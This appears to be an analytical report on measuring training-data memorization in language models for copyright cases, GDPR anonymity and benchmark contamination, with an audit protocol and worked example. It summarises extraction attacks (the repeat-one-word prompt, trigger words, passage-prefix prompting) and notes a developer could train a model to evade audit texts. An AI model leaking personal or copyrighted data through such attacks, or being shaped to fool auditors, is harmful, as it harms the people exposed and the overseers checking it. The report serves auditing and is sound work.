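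In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted the text-mining exception for assembling the training data but not for memorization during training. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Jakub Wyczik) objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the exception. OpenAI said it would appeal, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, so the judgment was not final when issued.

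In 2026, the same court reached a similar result in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because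 it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

Lemley and Cooper describe the London and Munich decisions as opposites. The courts did reach opposite legal conclusions, but they considered different evidence. In Munich, GEMA's case depended on lyrics that the model output. In London, Getty argued that an infringing copy need not contain the work (Tobitt, 2025), so its case did not depend on showing that the model had memorized any particular photograph. The London ruling is therefore weak authority for a case about a model that outputs a novel. Getty has permission to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

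Unlike the Munich court, the California court in *Bartz* did not treat memorization as decisive. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word, but still ruled that training on them was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The authors had not claimed that any infringing text reached users, since Anthropic's software filtered the output.

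Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no such defence for building a permanent library of pirated books. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle the case for $1.5 billion. The most expensive outcome so far therefore resulted from how a developer obtained its books, which nobody could have discovered by measuring the model.

### Does memorization amount to copying?

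Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model is a copy, in the copyright sense, of any training text it has memorized. They count a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct a substantial portion of it almost exactly from the model. In their view, memorization happens during training, so a user who extracts a passage does not cause the memorization, and a filter that blocks the passage does not remove it. According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), the US Copyright Office cited their work in a May 2025 report for the point that models learn patterns ranging from very abstract to very specific, the most specific being memorized text.

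Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. One of their arguments is about what counts as a copy. A PDF of a book is a copy because ordinary software can display it. An encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key holds the same information, but is arguably not a copy. They think extraction attacks are more like breaking the encryption than opening the file, because the attacker contributes knowledge of the work. In the open-weight book experiments, for example, the prompts were passages from the books themselves. Similarly, they argue that although researchers can use a brain scan to reconstruct a picture the person saw, the person's brain does not necessarily contain a copy of it.

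Matched controls rebut this argument for some books. The same kind of prompt does not work on books the model had never seen, as it would if the attacker's knowledge explained the matches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the "key" was also very short, since Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole book from its first few characters. The comparison with an encrypted file fits much better for passages such as those in *The Da Vinci Code* that count as memorized but that nobody could obtain by sampling. Whether a model is a copy probably has to be decided separately for each work.

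Haviv and colleagues also argue that the user, not the model, makes the copy. They rely on US decisions such as *Cablevision*, where the court held that recordings were made by the subscribers who chose the programmes, not by the company running the system. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is unlike a video recorder because training makes it better at producing some outputs than others. European courts have also held developers responsible. In Munich, the judges held OpenAI liable for the lyrics because the users' prompts were so simple. In London, Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports, the judge held Stability responsible for trade mark infringement in images that Stable Diffusion generated with Getty's watermark, because Stability controlled the training data.

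The comparison with MP3 files also came up in *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs' expert described training as a form of lossy compression. Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, considers this technically accurate but misleading. An MP3 encoder applies the same rules to every song and produces a version that listeners accept as equivalent. A language model keeps some works almost intact and most others hardly at all, so finding one memorized book does not show that the rest are in the model too. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues support Sag, because coverage varied widely among the 200 books they tested. They also show that the comparison is reasonable for the few works that a model can output almost in full.

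Sag adds that memorization matters for fair use only if it reaches users. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to apply a related test, whether extraction is straightforward. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. (Lemley discloses that he formerly represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.) Their test is narrower than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires only that reconstruction be possible. Courts applying it would have to consider the number of attempts, the length of the prompt and the cost, and decide how much effort is too much. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *What Copyright Can Learn from Memorization Measurements of Language Models*, also treat such measurements as relevant to copyright law.

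Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the best-known extraction studies, has warned against using his privacy research to settle copyright questions. Haviv and colleagues summarize three of his reasons: the attacks look for personal information, they do not show how a model behaves on average, and they give lower bounds on memorization rather than estimates. A plaintiff therefore cannot present an attack's success rate as the rate at which ordinary users receive copies, and because the figure is a lower bound, a developer cannot present it as the most the model has memorized.

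### Is an output a copy?

The largest body of evidence on outputs comes from the New York litigation. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes tests by experts on both sides, and its figures are OpenAI's account of those tests.

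| Test | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| Other analyses of copying in ChatGPT use | Publishers' | 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | OpenAI's | No copies |
| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 randomly chosen works | OpenAI's | 2.3% of the text on average |
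| More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Publishers' | Parts of under 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of the text of those works on average |

The conversation logs measure how often ChatGPT gives users copied text. Most people do not ask ChatGPT for old news articles, so one would expect a low rate even if the model had memorized many of them. The adversarial tests come closer to measuring what the model has memorized, and their results are much higher. A share of 2.6% is also not trivial, because the *Times* alone claims about six million articles, and each percentage point of those is 60,000 articles.

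The test that found no copies is weaker evidence than it seems. At the rate found in the logs, about one output in 830,000 would contain a copy, so a test of 68,000 outputs would find none about 92% of the time. If prompts like those in the test could produce copies of 0.4% of the 10.8 million works, or about 43,000, a random sample of 710 works would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

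The contents of the logs also depend on OpenAI's safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text. Comparing logs from before and after the filter would help separate what the model tends to output from what the product lets through, if users asked for similar things in both periods.

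The publishers' evidence has a corresponding weakness. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), the *Times* included an exhibit of copied articles in its complaint, and OpenAI asked the court to make the newspaper disclose the prompts used to produce them. Without the prompts and the number of failed attempts, nobody can tell how much text the tester supplied or how selective the examples are.

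In *Kadrey v. Meta*, testing helped Meta. Even with prompts designed to make Llama output its training text, Meta's expert could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. Later measurements were consistent with this, finding that Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But the same model had memorized much more of *Harry Potter*, so results for one author's books may not hold for another's, and the outcome of a case can depend on which authors sue.

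How closely an output must match a work to infringe also depends on the work. Haviv and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" protection in US law. A news report has thin protection because it consists mostly of facts, which copyright does not protect, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel has thick protection, which can cover its characters and the structure of its story. Verbatim matching is therefore a suitable measure for the *Times* case, while a novelist also needs a measure like CopyBench's counts of events and characters.

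Thick protection also explains why they say infringement does not require memorization. An image generator can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a scene that appears in none of its training images, and the drawing can infringe. Memorization is not enough to establish infringement either, since a model may output a memorized phone number or licence key, which copyright does not protect. They propose asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would have appeared without access to the work. Matched controls and retrained models already address the last question.

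A copied passage may also come from a web page that the chatbot retrieved while answering. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with its web-browsing feature. Retrieval also carries legal risk, since Szpunar advised the EU court that retrieving and reusing news articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. But text copied from a retrieved page is not evidence of memorization, so testers have to switch browsing off when they measure it.

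Stein had not decided the case by mid-November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on November 6 he allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs. The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft's fair use defense on training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

### An expert who used a language model

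In the Mosaic case, the parties dispute whether an expert witness may rely on a language model to judge whether a model has memorized a book. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports the defendants' objection in July that the authors' proposed expert merely prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers about memorization. In August, Mealey's reported the authors' reply that he is an expert in training and using language models and that his method of using a language model as a judge easily meets the standard for admission. They say he concludes that the model memorizes both their works and their styles.

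Under US federal rules, an expert's opinion must come from reliable methods, and judges often consider whether a method has a known error rate. CopyBench, for example, used a model to compare texts and checked the results against human annotators. That check gives a court a way to evaluate the method's reliability, which it would not have if an expert only reported ChatGPT's opinion that a passage looks memorized.

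ChatGPT is also a problematic judge because OpenAI probably trained it on many of the same books or on discussions of them. It may mistake a character that the model under test invented independently for one in the books, or report a resemblance based on what it memorized of the plot rather than on the output. The expert could measure this by giving ChatGPT a mixture of outputs, including some from models that had never trained on the authors' books, without saying which were which. How often ChatGPT reported memorization in those models' outputs would give an estimate of its false positive rate.

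Copyright does not protect an author's style, so evidence that a model can imitate one does not show that it copied a protected part of any book. If an expert's test combines style and text in one score, a court cannot tell how much of the score is legally relevant.

PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that the hearing has moved from October 30 to December 18, 2026.

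### Was the market harmed?

Harm to the market for a work is one of the factors in US fair use, and memorization matters to it mainly when copied output could replace the original. The rate at which ordinary users receive copies is therefore more relevant than the most an attacker could extract. A few dozen words of an old article are unlikely to replace a subscription. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three-quarters of a novel for $2.44, which could be a substitute for some readers if they knew how to get it. The experiment did not measure whether anyone does this instead of buying the book.

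Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* in June 2025, largely because the authors had too little evidence of market harm. He suggested that authors in other cases could succeed with evidence that they lose sales when models trained on novels fill the market with competing novels, even if none of the new books copies theirs. This theory, known as market dilution, does not require memorization. Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz* two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competitors.

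The evidence for dilution is now in dispute. In October 2026, Stein struck a supplemental report by the authors' expert, Michael Lasinski, and barred the authors from relying on a study of dilution (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). Lawyers for the Mosaic authors have told Breyer about the same study, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. Several of the outside briefs in the New York case challenge the theory as a whole (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

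Against the news publishers' claims, OpenAI offers a web traffic analysis by its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb. He used data on individual users to examine whether people visited the publishers' sites less after they began using ChatGPT, and found no effect. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts criticized this analysis but offered none of their own. As with a contamination audit, how informative a finding of no effect is depends on the smallest effect the analysis could have detected.

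Direct substitution has a clearer precedent. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had trained a legal research tool on the summaries in Thomson Reuters' rival product. The trial court rejected fair use in 2025, mainly because the tool competed with the original, and a federal appeals court has since ruled against Ross too. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the appeals court explicitly said this was not a generative AI case.

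In the EU, Szpunar's advice also relies on claims about the market. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 such claims and found that 18 had no source. In Schrepel's view, no competition authority has established the central claim, that publishers can bargain with a company such as Google.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. The owner of an anonymous model can therefore distribute it without regard to the GDPR. If a model is not anonymous, people whose details it holds may be able to demand access, correction or deletion.

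The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

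The opinion treats attacks as evidence and recommends documented tests against current methods, including membership inference, attribute inference (guessing a missing detail about a person) and reconstruction of training data. Authorities should also consider who has access to the model, since a published model is open to more attackers than one only a company's employees can use.

The standard concerns every person, so an average is weak evidence of whether a model meets it. Maricato extracted some people's contact details even though membership inference was weak on average, so an AUC near 0.5 does not show that a model is anonymous. Successful membership inference reveals something private about a person if it identifies their hospital record as training data, but may reveal nothing private if it identifies their blog post.

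The Board sets no numerical threshold for an insignificant likelihood. Measuring extraction as a probability would help, because an authority could then calculate how many attempts an attacker needs and roughly what they would cost. Rijo reports that a draft expert report for the Council of Europe cites a study in which extracting email signatures cost about $200, an amount an ordinary fraudster could easily afford. In the same study, certain trigger words reportedly made a model output up to 164 times as much memorized data as a neutral prompt.

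A negative test for memorization can quickly become outdated. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly made it output training data at 150 times its normal rate. An audit a week earlier would probably have missed this. A developer that relies on a finding of anonymity therefore has to repeat its tests as attacks improve.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data, because the model contains fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, not records about people. It accepted that a model's output can contain personal data. This distinction between a model and its output is hard to maintain when a model reproduces a private individual's full contact details, as GPT-2 did, since the information must have come from the model's parameters. In July 2025,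 France's authority, the CNIL, published guidance that is based on the Board's approach and advises developers to test whether attacks on a model can identify people in its training data.

The Board also says that if a developer processed personal data unlawfully during training but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to report that their attacks failed. An authority that accepts such a report needs to know whether the attacks could have succeeded on data the model had certainly memorized.

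## A common protocol for the three disputes

A data protection authority, a judge and someone comparing benchmark scores need the same basic facts about a test: what it measured, how often it raises false alarms and what it could have missed. Few studies report all three. The eight steps below combine practices from the three fields. Testers should complete the first five before they see any results, because choosing the prompts or the threshold afterwards can make a chance match look like evidence of memorization.

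1. Name the claim: exposure, memorization, extraction, score inflation or unlawful use. For extraction, also say whether the claim is about what a model can reproduce under targeted prompting or what it will reproduce in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) calls these capability and propensity.
2. Define the same text: the shortest run that counts, the number of edits allowed, and whether paraphrases and translations count.
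3. Fix the prompts and the access. Record how much of the text the prompts contain, how the model chooses tokens and how many attempts the tester will make.
4. Choose matched controls, including some that closely resemble training texts. Otherwise, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) point out in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, a company accused of misusing data could discredit the auditor by showing a jury how often the test flags such neighbours.
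5. Set the false positive rate according to the harm a false alarm would do, and count every text tested.
6. State the power, measured if possible on texts that were certainly in the training data.
7. Report the cost, including anything the tester had to know beforehand.
8. Say what a null result means, by giving the size of effect that the test could easily have missed.

### One model and three complaints

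Suppose a company releases a chat model and receives three complaints. Ines Marlow, a private individual, says the model reveals her phone number, which appears with her biography on twelve web pages. A novelist says the model has memorized a 6,000-token chapter. A customer doubts the model's score of 78% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

The company gives an auditor the model's exact probabilities. Before training, it also added twelve copies each of some invented biographies and unpublished chapters to the training data, so the auditor can measure how often the tests detect text known to be there. All the numbers are invented, and the costs assume a price of $1 per million tokens.

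| | Biography | Book chapter | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger can obtain the phone number | The model has memorized part of the chapter | Contamination raised the score |
| Same text | All ten digits, in any format | Exact passages of 50 tokens | The same question in any wording |
| Prompt | Name and town | The 50 tokens before each passage | The question alone |
| Access | 2,000 sampled answers | Exact probabilities | One answer per question |
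| Controls | 999 random numbers with the same area code | 999 chapters from novels newer than the model | 1,000 questions that the benchmark's creators withheld at random |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Result | The number appears 4 times and no control appears | 31 of 120 passages have a probability of at least one in a million; no control chapter has more than 2 | 78% on published questions, 76% on withheld ones |
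| Power | 80% for the invented biographies | 60% for the invented chapters | 80% for inflation of 4.7 points |
| Cost of the test | $0.20 | $12 | $2 |

Phone companies assign numbers more or less arbitrarily, so a model that had never seen Marlow's number would be no more likely to output it than any other number with the same area code. The real number ranks above all 999 controls, so the p-value is 1/1,000. The controls are essential for a secret this short because someone could guess it without the model, and *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that extracting such a secret is no evidence that the model memorized it.

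The phone number appeared in 0.2% of answers, so a stranger would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 100 tokens per attempt, that costs 15 cents. The stranger would also see wrong numbers and would have to find out which was right, perhaps by calling each one.

The chapter also beats all its controls, so it just meets the stricter 0.1% limit. That limit holds only if the novelist chose the chapter before testing. Someone who tested all 40 chapters of a novel the model had never seen, and reported only the best result, would have up to a 4% chance of making a false claim.

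For the benchmark, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 95% interval for the inflation runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points. This null result does not establish that the score is clean, because an inflation of 3 points would be consistent with the data and the audit would probably have missed it.

A null result on the phone number would not have proved the number safe either. At 80% power, the test misses one in five leaks of the kind the company inserted, and it may miss more if real web pages describe Marlow in varied ways.

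### Different claims, different verdicts

The model can reveal Marlow's number even if its average loss on her whole biography is no lower than on comparable unseen biographies, because ten digits hardly affect the average. Extracting the number also does not prove that the model trained on the biography, since it could have learned the number from a directory.

The novelist's result also depends on the claim. Suppose 18 of the 31 passages that stand out from the controls each have a probability of at least 0.00003 of being copied exactly in one attempt, which gives at least a 95% chance of an exact copy within 100,000 attempts. Trying all 120 passages that many times would cost $1,200 and reliably recover only those 18, or about 700 words, and whoever did this would need the book to write the prompts.

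Finally, suppose the auditor sends the model 10,000 everyday writing requests and finds no passage from the chapter. With 95% confidence, the model outputs such passages in less than about 0.03% of everyday requests. In this example, the model has memorized a quarter of the chapter's passages, can output 15% of them at considerable expense, and rarely or never gives them to ordinary users. The first figure matters most to a court deciding whether the model is a copy, and the last to one deciding whether the copying reduces the novelist's sales.

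For the benchmark, the auditor can show that the model was exposed to the questions without showing that its score is inflated. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 standard deviations lower on the published questions than on the withheld ones. With 1,000 questions in each group, that difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so the model almost certainly trained on some of the published questions or close versions of them, but its score may have barely risen as a result.

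### What an error costs

The right response to a positive test depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose a text has a 5% chance of having been in the training data, and a test then flags it. If the test flags 11% of members and 1% of non-members, the odds of membership rise elevenfold, from 1:19 to 11:19, which is a probability of 37%.

If the text is a medical record, and missing a real leak would do 20 times as much harm as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the developer should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so it should act at 37%. But civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely than not, so the same evidence about a novel would not establish that the developer had used the novel.

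Disputes over inflated scores are usually about how large the inflation is. If inflation is at most 5.7 points, the invented model is very probably better than an uncontaminated rival that scores 65%, but the audit cannot show that it is better than one that scores 77%. Detecting one point of inflation with the same power would take about 22,000 published and 22,000 withheld questions.

Missed cases also matter in court, because a developer may offer a negative test as evidence of innocence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* models a lawsuit as an exchange between a judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer who may have reworded the text before training. It finds that membership tests become much weaker after rewording and concludes that they are insufficient on their own. Rewording causes missed cases but does not make an innocent developer look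 guilty, so it undermines the developer's negative result more than an author's positive one. Matched controls address the paper's other objection, that a threshold set on one kind of text can fail on another.

### What only developers can supply

An outsider could not have run most of these tests, partly because outsiders cannot get exact probabilities from the model. Marlow's number appeared in four of 2,000 answers, so the auditor can say only that its probability is between about 0.05% and 0.5%. A single pass of the model would give the exact probability of any particular wording of the answer. A searchable index of the training data would answer most questions of exposure directly, at least for exact and near-exact copies.

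Random insertions and held-out twins have to exist before training begins. A held-out twin is a text that the developer could equally well have used but kept out by chance. Johnny Wei, who worked on Hubble, argues for both in his thesis (Wei (2026), *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data*). He starts from a simple regression:

Yᵢ = α + βDᵢ + εᵢ

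Yᵢ is a memorization score for text i, and Dᵢ is 1 if the text was in the training data and 0 otherwise. εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as how predictable the text is. β is the average effect of training on a text only if texts were randomly assigned to the training data, as in Hubble.

Wei applies this to Pythia, whose training set gave extra weight to some sources, such as Wikipedia, whose articles appeared three times. For each source, Wei compared up to 1,000 training documents with held-out counterparts from the Pile's random test portion. The two groups had nearly the same Min-K% scores. Wei concludes that extra weight does not by itself imply memorization. This is relevant to the *New York Times* case, in which the newspaper alleges that its articles received extra weight in training.

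The comparison's design is valid, but Min-K% is a weak measure. It performed close to chance on Pythia in better-controlled tests, so it could have missed a modest effect. Averaging over 1,000 documents can also hide a few that the model has memorized. Wei recommends that developers also hold out random samples of the high-quality text they use at the end of training, when memorization is more likely.

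### Spiking as a legal defence

Wei also makes a legal case for spiking, both with test items and with other material. He notes that courts can judge a technology by its behaviour or its structure. His example is Aereo, which streamed broadcast television through thousands of tiny antennas, assigning one to each user. The service was structured as many separate private transmissions, but it behaved like a cable company, which needs permission. The US Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, mainly because of that resemblance.

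Output filters and refusals are behavioural measures for a language model, while removing duplicates from the training data is a structural one. Wei classes spiking as structural too because it lets a developer show how well the other structural measures worked. A developer could tell a court that it removed duplicates and that, as a result, the model memorized only 2% of inserted passages, which is stronger than saying it intended to prevent memorization. But Aereo's defeat suggests that a good structure may not help a developer whose product gives users copies.

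Spiking has few drawbacks. The Hubble models trained on inserted text did no worse than the standard ones on general tests of ability. *Train Once, Answer All* ran ten experiments in a single training run and found them sufficiently independent of one another. Neither study used a model of commercial size, but the same insertions would make up a smaller share of a larger training set.

Wei acknowledges that incentives are a harder problem. A developer that measures its own model's memorization creates a record that opponents can demand in a lawsuit, and the results may be bad. He expects some developers to spike anyway because spiking allows the correction that Wei and colleagues tested, which makes benchmark scores more credible. Developers do not need to insert biographies or book passages to get that benefit, so regulators would probably have to ask for those.

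He also presents spiking as a compromise on access, because auditors can learn too little from a model's output alone and companies will not hand over everything. With access to the model and the list of inserted texts, an auditor could run many of the tests without seeing the rest of the training data. The list has to be trustworthy, since a developer that knows which texts auditors will check could train the model not to output them. An outside body could choose the texts and supply them among ordinary documents, so the developer could not easily identify them.

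### What developers disclose now

Developers currently disclose far less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that major developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the criteria and the list of companies also changed. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests for which it reported results.

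*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to 41 open-weight and open-source releases. Releases met 8.9 of them on average. None met the criterion on overlap with tests or the one on giving a third party direct access to the data. The criteria are strict, since a developer that reported overlap for only a few benchmarks got no credit. All 14 open-source releases did describe their data in enough detail for others to replicate it.

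Newer releases often come with less information. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and counted 38 criteria that the later release no longer met and 28 that it newly met. The report on the first Llama model listed the model's data sources and the share of each, but later Llama reports give only broader categories.

Some developers publish contamination checks. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in which a Claude model compares each solution to a SWE-bench problem with the original fix and scores it for memorization. *Section 6* of the notes reports that the model's gains held at every cutoff for this score, and that Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it could not resolve the contamination. Reporting several cutoffs is good practice, but some bugs have only one sensible fix, so readers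 also need to know how often the check flags solutions to problems the model cannot have seen.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summaries should help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, which compiles them, each summary gives a size range, a cutoff date and yes-or-no answers about source types. Neither Marlow nor the novelist could learn from this whether a particular text was in the training data.

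The summaries are also incomplete. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness to most of the summaries it found. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) points out that Google's summary for that model names sectors such as education and government instead of the large public datasets it was supposed to list.

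Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An evaluation could give auditors exact probabilities for a finished model, but they would have random insertions or held-out twins only if the developer had prepared these before training.

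### One method or several?

In *A Strategic Zero Draft*, Wei and Jia propose that NIST, the US standards agency, write a single standard for memorization that covers copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. They consider the research mature enough for a standard and describe three ways to measure memorization: observing a finished model, comparing training text with randomly held-out text, and inserting known sequences into the training data.

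The case for a common standard is strong because researchers in the three fields have made the same mistakes separately. Membership tests looked accurate when the non-members were newer than the members, and contamination detectors later looked accurate for the same reason. Near-duplicates have distorted the results of both extraction studies and membership tests. Shared controls would expose such errors once for everyone, and Hubble shows that one model can be trained on inserted text for all three disputes. Common reports would also make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient definition for each audience. A developer that told a privacy regulator that only exact matches count as leaks, but told customers that it had removed near-matches to benchmark items, would have to explain the difference.

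The main objection to a common protocol is that the three disputes concern different quantities. Che and colleagues prove that counterfactual memorization and extraction do not control each other, which rules out a single memorization score. A common procedure is still possible, since the hypothetical auditor followed the same eight steps for three different measures.

Personal attributes are harder to fit into this protocol. A model may infer from someone's public posts that they have a certain illness, although no document says so, so there is no text to match and there are no copies to count. Matched controls isolate the effect of memorization, but a correct guess can harm a person whether or not the model memorized anything. Suppose the model names the right illness for 30% of people whose posts were in the training data and for 25% of similar people whose posts were not. Memorization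 explains only 5 percentage points, but a privacy audit has to report the full 30% as well as the difference. A copyright claim or a contamination audit generally needs the difference.

A standard also cannot settle the legal tests. No count of matching tokens determines whether a similarity is substantial or a use is fair, and Wei and Jia say that a standard should inform courts, not replace them. In practice, an official threshold could still replace their judgment. If a standard defined copying as a match of 50 tokens, a developer could block every such match and claim to comply, even if its model still output passages with one word changed in every thirty, or the plot of a novel in new words.

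Developers can optimize for any published metric, and a common standard makes this problem worse because they would all optimize for the same one. Auditors can limit this by using new inserted texts for each model and by testing for near-verbatim and non-literal copying as well as exact matches. A standard should therefore specify how testers choose controls, count errors and report costs, but the measure and the acceptable error rate should depend on the dispute.
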